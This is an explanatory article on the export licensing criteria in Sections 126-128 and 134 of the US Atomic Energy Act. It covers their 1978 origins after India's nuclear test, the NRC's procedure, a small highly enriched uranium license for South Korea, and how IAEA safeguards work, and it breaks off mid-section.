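# Export license criteria in Sections 127 and 128 of the Atomic Energy Act

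## Nuclear export licensing and the 1978 law

Sections 127 and 128 of the Atomic Energy Act list the conditions for exporting reactors, nuclear fuel and certain related technology from the United States for peaceful use. Congress added both sections in the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*, which President Jimmy Carter signed on March 10, 1978. Each condition is a fixed statutory criterion, meaning that the law itself states it and an agency must find it met before issuing a license. For reactors and nuclear material, that agency is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent body that also regulates American nuclear power plants. Export controls on most other goods, including advanced AI chips, leave far more to the licensing agency's discretion. Whether Congress should also fix conditions for chip exports in law is under debate in 2026.

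### Why civil exports carry a weapons risk

A nuclear explosive needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to obtain. Civil nuclear power uses closely related materials and some of the same industrial processes. Natural uranium contains less than one percent uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to the few percent that most power reactors need, but an enrichment plant can also reach the much higher levels suitable for a bomb. The White House's April 1977 *Fact Sheet on the Proposed Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy Act of 1977* put the amount of highly enriched uranium needed for one bomb at about 15 kilograms.

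The other route is through the reactor. While it operates, some of the uranium in its fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which remains in the spent fuel. Reprocessing chemically separates that plutonium and the leftover uranium from the rest. It can recover fuel for a utility or provide a government with plutonium for weapons. *Assessment of U.S. and International Controls Over the Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy*, a 1976 report by the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, stated that a reactor powering a city of a million people also produces enough plutonium each year for numerous weapons, once separated. It also cited a forecast by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that by 1985 nearly 40 countries would have enough plutonium in their spent fuel for a few bombs each. Because the forecast counted plutonium still inside the fuel, it shows how far reactor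 exports had spread the raw material, but not how many governments could reprocess it or wanted to.

US law sorts these goods under a few terms, most of which *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2025) explains. Source material is uranium or thorium that has not been enriched. Special nuclear material is plutonium, uranium-233 (which reactors can make from thorium) and enriched uranium. A production or utilization facility is a reactor, or a plant that makes or separates special nuclear material. In 1978, Congress added sensitive nuclear technology, which is non-public information important to enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water production. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and a reactor that uses it can run on natural, unenriched uranium.

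### Safeguards and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and affiliated with the United Nations, promotes peaceful nuclear energy and also checks on it. Its safeguards use accounting and inspections to detect diversion of nuclear material. They do not physically prevent diversion but, as the Comptroller General explained, are meant to deter governments through the prospect of early exposure. In 1976 IAEA inspectors had no authority to look for undeclared facilities or to require guards and locks, and US and IAEA officials generally conceded that a determined country could evade the system if it accepted the cost and the risk of discovery.

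The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since March 1970, gave the IAEA much more to inspect. The treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear explosives and accepts IAEA safeguards on its entire peaceful nuclear program. Under Article III(2), a member may not send nuclear material, or equipment specially designed or prepared to process, use or produce special fissionable material (roughly what US law calls special nuclear material), to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the nuclear material involved.

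In countries that had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA inspected only particular facilities or batches of material, so a government could buy one reactor under safeguards and run another without them.

### India's 1974 test

India, which had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, set off what it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion" on May 18, 1974. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had agreed to supply in 1955 and that started up in July 1960. The United States provided the heavy water. According to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), Canada and the United States had supplied these under weak safeguards, and the test surprised the U.S. government.

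With so little inspection, the main restraint was the wording of the supply contracts, which India and the United States interpreted differently. Schneider's *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), an American diplomat's cable from the day of the test, reviews the record. In 1956 India had promised to use the heavy water for research into, and use of, atomic energy "for peaceful purposes". In 1970 the State Department told the Indian government that no nuclear explosive could count as peaceful, whatever its intended purpose, but India did not accept this. A State Department cable from September 1970, now in the National Security Archive, shows that officials took the same position on Tarapur, an Indian power station that used American fuel. They interpreted a general guarantee as a ban on all explosive devices.

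Their technical point was sound, since devices for digging canals and for destroying cities use the same technology. But the contract did not state this, and it remained unclear whether India had breached it. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156*, a memorandum written after the test, an official wanted to establish whether American heavy water had helped make the plutonium, but advised waiting until the United States had finished seeking assurances from India about Tarapur. Some three decades later, Under Secretary of State Robert Joseph told senators that the department still could not say conclusively whether India had violated the 1956 contract, according to the Electricity Forum's *United States aims to set aside India reactor controversy*.

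After the test, the United States brought other exporting countries together in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2012), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the group as a direct response to India's explosion. Congress also began to examine individual exports more closely. An index of NRC documents from May and June 1976 lists a proposed Senate resolution on sending nuclear material to India and a State Department reply to Senator Abraham Ribicoff about the American heavy water at CIRUS. Ribicoff later became one of the leading figures behind the 1978 Act.

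Meanwhile, demand for reactors was rising among many governments after the 1973 oil embargo. In 1976, forecasters expected the number of reactors worldwide to quadruple to 800 within ten years.

### Licensing before the Act

Since 1954 the United States had required an agreement for cooperation before major nuclear exports. Each of these treaty-like agreements sets the terms of nuclear trade with a particular partner. By 1976 the country had agreements with 28 countries, with the IAEA and with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. All contained guarantees against weapons use, but the Comptroller General found that most prohibited only military uses and did not expressly rule out "peaceful" explosives, an omission that India had exploited. The agreements contained no specific requirements for physical security and did not mention plants that a buyer might build by copying American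 technology.

Responsibility for nuclear exports was divided among several agencies. After Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC began licensing reactors and most nuclear material in January 1975. The Commerce Department still licensed reactor components under a 1963 arrangement made when the trade was small. Component exports came to $500,000 in a six-month sample from 1962; in the first nine and a half months of 1975, components and multipurpose nuclear items together came to $85 million. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), a forerunner of the Department of Energy, could ship material directly to foreign governments without an NRC license or written criteria on quantity or type. Its records listed about 83 metric tons of low-enriched uranium for India in 1967 alone. ERDA also had sole authority over retransfers, in which one foreign country passes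 American material to another. The auditors counted about 575 retransfers between 1961 and 1974, and at least 19 violations of the retransfer rules in roughly the last three years of that period. ERDA did not consider the violations significant in number or quantity. More troubling, it had not informed the NRC of retransfers, so in theory it could have sent material to a country that the NRC had just refused.

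The NRC applied a very general test to its own licenses: whether the export would harm the common defense and security. It relied heavily on the State Department for the facts, and nobody had settled which agency would prevail if the two disagreed. The NRC believed it had the final authority, while other agencies pointed to the President's authority over foreign policy.

Foreign buyers complained that they could not count on American supply. The United States had built about 70 percent of the world's reactors, but customers could now turn to France, West Germany, Canada, the Soviet Union and others. Doubts about American enrichment capacity were also pushing some countries to develop their own. This threatened non-proliferation as well as sales, because a country that builds an enrichment plant to protect itself from an unreliable supplier also acquires a way to make bomb material. The NRC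 told the auditors that reliability depended as much on predictable regulation as on the capacity to produce fuel.

### What Congress set out to fix

Carter's 1977 proposal tried to address both problems. The White House fact sheet listed four conditions that would apply to exports immediately: IAEA safeguards, no explosive use, and American approval for retransfers and for reprocessing. New and renegotiated agreements would also require non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all their nuclear holdings. The White House argued against imposing new license conditions unilaterally and warned that some rival proposals in Congress could halt American nuclear exports immediately.

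Congress went further than Carter had asked. It added physical security and sensitive nuclear technology to the list of export criteria, and it made the broader safeguards requirement a separate license condition. That condition applied only to applications filed more than eighteen months after the Act, or to first shipments at least two years after it. In 1976 the Comptroller General had recommended a similar rule, under which future cooperation would depend on treaty membership or on safeguards over a country's whole program, with rare exceptions for national security.

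Congress paired the new criteria with a commitment to buyers, directing the NRC to authorize exports "on a timely basis" once "all the applicable statutory requirements are met" and declaring that the United States should confirm its reliability as a supplier to countries with effective non-proliferation policies. Carter, in his *Statement on Signing H.R. 8638 Into Law* (1978), said that the Act would make licensing "more predictable". Buyers can see in advance what a published list of criteria requires, which they cannot do with a general test of harm to national security. Existing customers had less reason to be pleased, because the new criteria applied to exports under agreements they had already signed, after a grace period at most. Carter acknowledged that friendly countries might have to adjust.

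The Act left several agencies involved in nuclear exports, and their division of work has lasted. The NRC licenses exports of reactors and their critical parts, other production or utilization facilities, and source and special nuclear material. The State Department does not license these exports but sends the NRC the executive branch's judgment on whether an export would harm the common defense and security. The Department of Energy authorizes American companies and individuals to share technology or give other help that contributes to making special nuclear material abroad. The Commerce Department licenses nuclear-related dual-use items, which also have non-nuclear uses.

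### The seven criteria

Section 127 contains six criteria, which have kept their 1978 wording in the U.S. Code's *Criteria governing United States nuclear exports*:

1. IAEA safeguards, as Article III(2) requires, will apply to the exported material or facility, to earlier exports under the same agreement for cooperation, and to special nuclear material used in them or produced through their use.
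2. Nobody will use the export, earlier exports under the agreement, or special nuclear material produced through their use for a nuclear explosive device or for research on or development of one.
3. The exported material or facility, and special nuclear material used in it or produced through its use, will have adequate physical security.
4. The recipient will not retransfer the exported material, facility or sensitive nuclear technology, or special nuclear material produced through the use of exported material, without prior US approval.
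5. The recipient will not reprocess exported material or special nuclear material produced through its use, or alter irradiated fuel that contains exported material, without prior US approval.
6. Sensitive nuclear technology may leave the United States only if the first five conditions will also apply to any nuclear material or equipment that the recipient produces or builds with it.

Section 128 adds a seventh criterion, which applies only to exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. The recipient must have IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities at the time of the export, including those with no connection to the United States.

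## Which exports are covered and who finds the criteria met

Sections 127 and 128 set conditions for an export, and Section 126, which Congress added in the same 1978 Act, establishes who applies them. In 1976 the NRC and other agencies had disagreed about whose view would prevail. Section 126 requires two approvals to export a reactor or nuclear material. The Secretary of State must report the executive branch's judgment that the export will not harm the common defense and security, and the NRC must find that the export meets the statutory criteria.

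### What needs a license

Section 126, which OpenJurist's *42 USC 2155* reproduces, covers production or utilization facilities, source material and special nuclear material. It also covers material that the Department of Energy distributes, when the law requires a license or someone requests one. That narrowed a gap the Comptroller General had described two years earlier, when the department's predecessor could send fuel directly to foreign governments. An exporter cannot avoid the procedure by asking for an exemption, because the NRC must follow the same steps before granting one.

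Section 126 does not include sensitive nuclear technology. Section 127 has a criterion for it, but the NRC's list of criteria omits that criterion because the Department of Energy authorizes Americans to share nuclear know-how abroad.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's detailed rules are in *Part 110—Export and Import of Nuclear Equipment and Material* of the federal code, which provides for general and specific licenses. A specific license goes to a named exporter who has applied for it. A general license is written into the regulations and lets anyone ship without applying if their goods and destination fit its description. For example, one general license lets American companies send certain reactor components to approved countries.

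General licenses also require both approvals. The executive branch may give its judgment for a whole category of exports if the category "lacks significance for nuclear explosive purposes". The NRC then considers the category when it writes the rule, and nobody reviews individual shipments in advance. The rest of the procedure applies to specific licenses.

### The executive branch's judgment

The NRC must begin reviewing an export license application immediately and, as far as feasible, run its review alongside the executive branch's. If the NRC sees a problem early, it can send questions to the executive branch, which must address them in its written reply.

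The State Department gathers the views of the other departments concerned. Section 126 covers the administrative process in unusual detail, evidently because Congress worried that applications would get lost between agencies. It called for the Secretaries of State, Energy, Defense and Commerce and the NRC to agree on procedures that set explicit deadlines for each agency's views, named the officials responsible for meeting them, and provided a route for appealing disagreements to higher authorities. The procedures were also meant to identify controversial applications early so that diplomacy could begin in time.

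The executive branch must give its judgment within sixty days of receiving the application. The Secretary of State may allow more time if doing so is in the national interest, but must then notify the foreign affairs committees of both houses of Congress.

The NRC may not issue a license until the executive branch judges that the export would not be harmful, which is known as a non-inimicality judgment. If the executive branch concludes that the export would be harmful, the application fails, and Section 126 provides no appeal.

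The Secretary must also tell the NRC how far the export meets the criteria and how far the buyer's government has kept to its agreement for cooperation, so each new application takes account of the buyer's past conduct. The Secretary may also discuss whether the sale would encourage the buyer to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whether a refusal would seriously damage American non-proliferation aims, or whether another supplier would hold the buyer to nearly identical conditions. These policy considerations can lead the State Department to support a sale, but the NRC cannot accept them in place of an unmet criterion when it makes its own finding.

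### The NRC's finding

Under Section 126, the NRC must make a "reasonable judgment" that takes account of the buyer's assurances and any "other information" that the NRC or the rest of the federal government holds. An assurance is a recipient government's formal promise to meet a license condition, normally given in a diplomatic note or letter for a particular application. The other information can include IAEA findings, embassy reporting and intelligence.

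None of this proves that the criteria are met, and most of them cannot be proved because they concern the future. They require that safeguards will apply to the reactor, that nobody will use its plutonium in an explosive, and that the buyer will not pass the fuel on without consent. A power reactor can run for sixty years, so the NRC is predicting the conduct of future governments. The requirement of safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities is closest to a present fact, because it refers to the time of export. The NRC can compare it with the country's current safeguards agreement, but that comparison would not reveal a hidden plant.

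Section 126 does not rank promises above or below other evidence. On a natural reading, a clear assurance is enough if nothing contradicts it, but not if solid intelligence does. When the intelligence is thin or the agencies read it differently, the word "reasonable" gives the NRC considerable discretion. An assurance under Section 127 has to exclude nuclear explosive devices by name, which removes the kind of doubt that surrounded India's 1956 promise, but the NRC must still judge whether the government giving the assurance is sincere.

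The NRC also relies largely on evidence gathered by others. It has no intelligence service, and Section 126 neither requires nor forbids it to visit countries or sites when it considers how IAEA safeguards work there. It can ask the State Department for data and recommendations at any time, and an unanswered question can delay the finding. The 1978 Act left the NRC reliant on the State Department for facts but gave it the right to publicly draw a different conclusion from them.

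Under Section 126, the NRC must find that the export meets the criteria "or their equivalent", so it can accept a commitment that has the same effect as a criterion but different wording. This is useful with foreign partners, whose agreements and domestic laws rarely use the wording of an American statute. It also loosens the criteria somewhat, because Section 126 does not define "equivalent" and someone has to decide what qualifies.

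The NRC can speed up its review of similar exports in two ways. It may make a single finding for several applications if they are for exports to the same country at about the same time, with similar significance for nuclear explosives and under reasonably similar circumstances. It may also find that nothing material has changed since it last approved an export to that country under the full procedure, and that finding replaces a fresh one on each criterion. A typical case would be a utility buying its fifth load of fuel for one reactor. A mistake in the original finding can then carry over from license to license until some event prompts a new review. The NRC may decline to use either shortcut, and no court may review that choice.

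### Deadlines and refusals

Once all the statutory requirements are satisfied, the NRC must approve the export, because Section 126 provides that it "shall" grant the request. The agency therefore cannot refuse an export that meets the criteria because of an objection outside the statute, just as it cannot approve one that fails them. The non-inimicality test is broad enough to cover many objections, but they must concern the common defense and security.

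The NRC has sixty days to act on an application after receiving a favorable executive branch judgment. If it needs longer, it must explain the delay to the applicant in writing and send further reports as appropriate. The next deadline is sixty days after that, or 180 days after the application came in if every stage takes the full time allowed without an extension. Public proceedings on the export stop this clock, as do further questions that the NRC sent to the executive branch in the first sixty days. A new sixty-day period then starts when the proceedings end or the executive branch has answered in full.

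If the executive branch favors an export but the NRC cannot make the finding, the NRC must publish its decision, with its reasons and any dissenting or separate views from the commissioners, and send the application to the President. The President may authorize the export by executive order if he determines that withholding it would seriously prejudice American non-proliferation objectives or otherwise jeopardize the common defense and security. He may also do so on the same grounds if the NRC has missed the final deadline. In either case, Congress first has sixty days of continuous session to object.

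Before 1978, an awkward export application could be left undecided. The commission must now publish its reasons when it refuses to license an export, and anyone who still wants the export has to respond to those reasons.

### Which criteria apply to which goods

The NRC has put the statutory criteria into a single regulation, 10 CFR 110.42. *Export licensing criteria* in the eCFR, the government's online code (current to July 10, 2026), sorts exports into groups with very different criteria. The table shows the main groups. The column for highly enriched uranium covers its use in research and test reactors as fuel or as targets, which operators irradiate to make isotopes.

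| Test | Reactors and nuclear material | Components | Highly enriched uranium for research reactors | Byproduct material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No nuclear explosive use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adequate physical security | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| US consent to retransfer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| US consent to reprocessing or altering irradiated fuel | Yes, for material | No | Yes | No |
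| Safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities (non-nuclear-weapon states) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Export under an agreement for cooperation | Facilities, and special nuclear material above a small amount | No | Above the same small amount | No |
| Not inimical to the common defense and security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No unreasonable risk to public health and safety in the United States | Facilities only | No | No | No |
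| Added tests on low-enriched alternatives | No | No | Yes | No |

Section 109 of the Act sets the criteria for exporting components. Under it, the NRC decides which parts and substances matter enough for explosive purposes to need control. The section also covers deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen in heavy water, and nuclear-grade graphite, when they are for nuclear use. The criteria are IAEA safeguards, no explosive use, US consent to retransfer and the non-inimicality judgment. The buyer's country needs neither an agreement for cooperation nor safeguards on all its nuclear activities. In principle, an American company could sell pumps or control-rod drives for a safeguarded reactor in a country that could not lawfully buy the reactor itself. The shorter list of criteria is defensible because most components are useless without fuel, which must meet the full list if it comes from the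 United States. This argument is weaker when the fuel comes from elsewhere.

Highly enriched uranium faces the strictest criteria because it is the one civil fuel that a government or a thief could put into a weapon without further enrichment. Section 134, which Congress added in 1992, sets three conditions beyond the ordinary criteria. The reactor must have no available fuel or target below 20 percent uranium-235, the recipient must promise to switch to one as soon as it can be used, and the United States must be actively developing one for that reactor. Together, these conditions make any export a temporary measure until the reactor can switch. The third condition is unusual because the buyer has no control over it. If the United States stopped the work, a reactor operator who had met every obligation would still lose the supply.

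Under the regulation, a replacement fuel or target "can be used" only if the Department of Energy's program for converting research reactors has qualified it. The reactor must also be able to carry out "the large majority" of its experiments and isotope production with the replacement, without a large percentage increase in total operating costs. An operator therefore cannot reject a replacement over a minor loss of performance. The definition does not put a number on "large" in either case, so the NRC has to use its judgment.

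The regulation also still contains separate criteria for exporting highly enriched uranium to make medical isotopes. The NRC checks that the recipient country requires the material to be used only for isotope production, and that the reactor already runs on low-enriched fuel or is covered by an agreement with the United States to convert to it. This text is out of date because the American Medical Isotopes Production Act of 2012 provided for an end to such exports, and the ban took effect in January 2022.

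Exports of byproduct material, which includes radioactive substances such as the cobalt-60 in radiotherapy machines, must meet only the non-inimicality test, as must exports of uranium and thorium for non-nuclear uses. For more dangerous sources, the NRC must also consider whether the recipient's government authorizes it to hold the material, whether the importing country can manage the source safely and securely, and whether the recipient has ever tried to buy such material illegally or been refused it by another authority. For the largest sources, the NRC also considers whether the importing government consents.

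Unlike the criteria for reactors, these questions are factors the NRC must consider, and an unfavorable answer does not automatically end the application. If the importing country lacks the capacity to manage a source, for instance, the NRC looks at whether exceptional circumstances, such as a considerable medical need, justify the export anyway. The NRC does no such weighing for a reactor application that fails the safeguards criterion. The regulation therefore allows guided discretion for some exports and reserves fixed conditions for goods that could contribute to a nuclear explosive.

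Under a special rule for radioactive waste, the receiving country must first be told about the shipment. It must then find that it has the capacity and the regulatory system to manage and dispose of the waste, and must consent to receive it.

### License criteria and the guarantees in an agreement

Several of the criteria overlap with Section 123 of the Act, which requires similar promises in every new agreement for cooperation. A partner must guarantee safeguards, physical security and no explosive use, and must accept American consent rights over retransfer and reprocessing. Section 123 goes further than the license criteria in some respects. Its guarantee against explosive use also covers any other military purpose, and its consent rights also cover enrichment and the storage of weapon-usable material. The United States must also have the right to demand its exports back if a non-nuclear-weapon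 partner tests a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement.

A Section 123 guarantee is a foreign government's obligation to the United States, while a license criterion binds the NRC under American law. The two governments negotiate the guarantee once, Congress reviews it, and it then lasts for decades. The NRC must apply the criteria to every export application, so an agreement permits trade without ensuring that any particular shipment will be licensed. If a partner violates a guarantee while the agreement is in force, the United States has a legal complaint under the agreement, and the criteria bar the NRC from licensing more fuel exports until it can reasonably find that the guarantees will be kept.

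Congress also adopted the criteria because many partners' agreements in 1978 lacked some of the new conditions, and it could not rewrite those agreements alone. But it could forbid the NRC to license exports that did not meet the criteria, which gave the partners a reason to renegotiate. Section 126 made an exception for the criteria on retransfer and reprocessing. They would not block continued cooperation for the first thirty days, or for another twenty-three months if the partner agreed to talks. After that, the President could extend the exception a year at a time for a group of nations.

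Counsel Stack's *Export licensing procedures* lists the orders by which Presidents from Carter to Clinton extended Euratom's exception sixteen times between 1980 and 1995. Congress surely did not expect the extensions to continue for so long. A new agreement followed in 1996. So the license criterion did not quickly bring a partner as important as western Europe to an agreement, and the fixed rule survived only because Congress had included a way to postpone it.

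The regulation connects the two systems directly. A reactor, or more than 0.003 "effective kilograms" of special nuclear material, may go abroad only under the terms of an agreement for cooperation, with an exception for plutonium that is mostly plutonium-238. An effective kilogram is a measure that gives more weight to material closer to bomb grade. For uranium enriched to at least 1 percent, one multiplies its weight by the square of its enrichment:

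effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × (fraction of uranium-235)²

The threshold is 1.2 kilograms of uranium at the 5 percent enrichment of ordinary reactor fuel, and about 3.5 grams at 93 percent enrichment.

### A license for South Korea

The criteria apply even to very small exports of highly enriched uranium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Small HEU shipment licensed for South Korea's Kijang reactor* (2025) reports that the NRC issued license XSNM3854 to Mirion Technologies, an American maker of radiation instruments, on December 18, 2025. The company may export 0.00462 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, containing 0.00432 kilograms of uranium-235, in six assemblies that will measure neutrons in the Kijang research reactor. The White House's 1977 figure for a bomb was 15 kilograms, more than three thousand times the amount licensed.

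The export needs an agreement for cooperation because it is just over the limit of 0.003 effective kilograms. The 0.00462 kilograms of uranium is about 93.5 percent uranium-235, and multiplying the weight by 0.935 squared gives roughly 0.0040 effective kilograms. The same weight of ordinary reactor fuel would be hundreds of times below the limit. South Korea has had its current agreement since 2015.

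South Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. Those safeguards support the findings on two criteria, which require safeguards on the exported uranium and on all of the country's peaceful nuclear activities. The second applies because South Korea is a non-nuclear-weapon state. To find that the ban on explosive use is met, the NRC can rely on the treaty and on the guarantee that Section 123 required in the 2015 agreement.

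South Korea also shows why the finding includes "other information". In 2004 its government disclosed that scientists had enriched a little uranium in 2000 and separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s without declaring either to the IAEA, even though government promises had covered both periods. The IAEA's governing board expressed serious concern but did not refer the matter to the UN Security Council, and the agency later concluded that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. An official considering a license in 2025 could reasonably give the later record more weight, but it would be unreasonable to ignore the earlier one.

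This shipment requires little physical security. Under the IAEA's recommendations, the lowest of the three protection categories for highly enriched uranium begins above 15 grams, and the shipment contains less than a third of that. The agreement requires U.S. consent for retransfer, so the reactor's operator could not send the monitors to another country without it. Reprocessing and alteration also require U.S. consent, although anyone is unlikely to want to recover a few grams of uranium from used instruments.

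The executive branch would still have to judge that this export, or any export in its category, would not be inimical to the common defense and security. The quantity is tiny, the buyer is an ally, and the material would be used in a research reactor designed for low-enriched fuel. The health and safety test does not apply because the export is not a facility.

On an ordinary reading, the added tests of Section 134 don't apply to Mirion's export either, because they cover highly enriched uranium for use "as a fuel or target", and a neutron monitor is an instrument. If Mirion had wanted to send the same few grams as a fuel sample, the NRC would have had to find that no low-enriched substitute existed, that the Korean operator had promised to switch to one when it became available, and that the United States was developing it.

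South Korea is an easy case, and its license shows how the procedure normally works. Most of the criteria depend on commitments the country made years ago, so for a new application officials mainly confirm that those commitments cover the material and that nothing has undermined them.

### What the NRC need not consider

A list of criteria can also limit the grounds on which opponents challenge an export. In 1980 the NRC licensed Westinghouse to export a nuclear power reactor to the Philippines for a site at Bataan, a region with earthquakes and volcanoes. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the NRC should have examined the danger to people living there. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1981), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the license. Neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the National Environmental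 Policy Act, which requires environmental impact statements, required the NRC to evaluate health, safety and environmental effects inside the recipient country.

The current regulation makes the same distinction. The NRC asks whether exporting a facility would pose an unreasonable risk to public health and safety "in the United States", so a reactor that was safe from a proliferation standpoint could meet every criterion even if it endangered people nearby.

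The argument for this is that the Philippine government had chosen the site and was responsible for regulating it, so an American agency that reviewed such decisions would be taking over part of another country's government. The argument against it is that a country buying its first reactor may have few experienced regulators, and the exporting country knows the design far better. The court decided what existing law required the NRC to do, not which policy was better. Congress could add a foreign safety criterion.

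### Changing the rules

The NRC has been rewriting Part 110 in 2026. An executive order of May 2025 required it to revise its regulations wholesale, and its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a rule called "Revisions to Export Requirement". The statement describes the rule as an effort to streamline Part 110 that is expected to save the agency and industry money. It classifies the rule as deregulatory and does not mention the export criteria.

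The date for the final rule has kept moving. In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed it as June 18. By July 6 it was September 1, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), a tracker that takes its dates from the NRC's planning pages. The tracker's September 1 edition gave August 27, which had already passed. That may mean the NRC had published the rule, but a date on a planning page is weak evidence, and publication remains unconfirmed. The NRC planned to go directly to a final rule without public comment, so there was no proposed text to show what it intended.

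The criteria had not changed as of July 10, 2026. The eCFR shows October 2021 as the latest amendment to 10 CFR 110.42, so the NRC's "Sunset Rule" of January 2026 did not amend this section, though it affected Part 110. In a later rule, the NRC could widen its general licenses, simplify its forms or shorten its own steps, but it cannot drop a condition that Congress wrote into Sections 109, 127, 128 or 134. A wider general license could still matter a good deal in practice, because more exports would no longer need individual review.

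Only Congress can change the criteria. If one house passes a joint resolution that adds or modifies a criterion, Section 126 requires the other to consider it under expedited procedures.

The ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant mainly to speed up domestic nuclear licensing, requires the NRC to notify congressional committees when it licenses certain sensitive exports to countries that lack either of two commitments. One is an Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors more information and access to help them find undeclared activities. The other is the 2005 amendment to the main treaty on the physical protection of nuclear material. The requirement covers fresh fuel containing special nuclear material other than low-enriched uranium, reactors that use such fuel, and plants or components for reprocessing or for separating plutonium or uranium-233. The Act does not make either commitment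 a condition of a license, so the NRC may approve an export without them if it notifies Congress.

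## Safeguards and the ban on explosive use

Criterion 1 of Section 127 requires international inspection of what the United States exports, and criterion 2 forbids the use of those exports in nuclear explosives. Criterion 6 extends these conditions, and those on security, retransfer and reprocessing, to plants that a buyer builds with American know-how. These numbers follow the statute, but in the NRC's regulation, as published in the eCFR, criterion 6 covers safeguards on all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities.

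### What the safeguards criterion covers

Criterion 1, as worded in the U.S. Code, calls for "IAEA safeguards as required by Article III(2)" of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The words "as required by" incorporate the treaty's standard, including its exceptions. For example, a government may ask the IAEA to exempt material used in gram quantities or less as a sensing component in an instrument. The 4.6 grams of highly enriched uranium that the NRC licensed for neutron monitors at South Korea's Kijang reactor appear to fit that description. If South Korea obtained an exemption, the export would arguably still satisfy criterion 1, because the treaty's safeguards system allows such exemptions.

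The same words matter more for exports to the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. Article III(2) restricts only exports to other countries, so on a plain reading criterion 1 requires no inspections when American uranium goes to France or China. Criterion 2 applies to every country, so a Chinese power reactor running on American fuel is barred from supplying plutonium for Chinese warheads, but criterion 1 does not require anyone to check. Section 123, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Effect of international arrangements*, partly makes up for this by requiring every partner to guarantee whatever safeguards its agreement for cooperation contains.

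Criterion 1 also covers reactors and material that the United States exported earlier under the same agreement. If a country bought an American reactor in 1985, has since barred inspectors from it, and now wants American fuel for a second reactor, the NRC cannot make the finding for the new fuel, even if inspectors would have full access to that fuel. Letting the agreement expire does not end the safeguards requirement for the old reactor, at least if the agreement follows the 1978 rules, because Section 123 requires the partner to guarantee safeguards for as long as it controls the exported items.

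Criterion 1 also covers special nuclear material "used in or produced through the use" of these exports. If a Russian company supplies enriched fuel for an American-built reactor, both the fuel and the plutonium that forms in it need safeguards. Plutonium produced from American fuel in a Russian-built reactor needs them too. The criterion does not cover a foreign-built reactor running on foreign fuel.

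Section 127 does not list heavy water, the American contribution to India's CIRUS reactor. The NRC licenses it under the shorter list of criteria for components, which require safeguards on the heavy water and bar its explosive use but do not mention material produced through its use. This omission probably matters less than it seems to, because Article III(2) requires safeguards on the nuclear material that a buyer makes with such an export. An official could also reasonably conclude that heavy water that helped make a bomb's plutonium was "used for" the bomb. Still, the dispute with India was over what a general phrase covered, and the fuller wording would leave less room for such a dispute.

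### Item-specific safeguards in practice

Criterion 1 alone requires only item-specific safeguards, which cover a particular export and the material made with it. Most countries have broader agreements with the IAEA. According to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency worked under item-specific agreements in three countries that year: India, Israel and Pakistan. It concluded that the items under safeguards there had "remained in peaceful activities". All three countries have nuclear weapons, and the conclusion does not cover their facilities and materials outside safeguards.

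At a reactor, the work begins with a declaration. The government gives the IAEA the reactor's design, including how much fuel it holds and how the fuel moves through the building, and inspectors check the design on site. The operator then keeps records of all nuclear material, the government sends reports, and inspectors compare both with what they find. The sum for any period is simple:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

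Reactor fuel comes in assemblies, which are bundles of fuel rods that inspectors can count one by one, so none should be missing. At a plant that handles liquids or powders, the amount of material unaccounted for is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has some error.

Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. A broken seal shows that someone has opened a container, and a camera over a storage pool can record a fuel assembly leaving it. Inspectors also have to consider ways an operator might cheat, such as falsifying shipping records, putting dummy assemblies in the pool, or borrowing fuel from another plant during an inspection. Item-specific safeguards are especially vulnerable to borrowing, because the country may own other fuel that no inspector has counted.

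Item-specific agreements also let a government, with the IAEA's consent, have safeguards suspended on spent fuel it sends for reprocessing if it places other, previously uninspected material under safeguards instead. The total under inspection stays comparable, but inspectors may no longer be watching the plutonium from the American export. This substitution does not fit the literal wording of criterion 1, so the NRC would have to decide whether it was acceptable under Section 126, which allows the NRC to accept the "equivalent" of a criterion.

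### How much and how fast

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. The figure allows for losses during processing, so it is larger than the amount in a finished weapon. Inspectors aim to detect a government's removal of one significant quantity, whether all at once or a little at a time.

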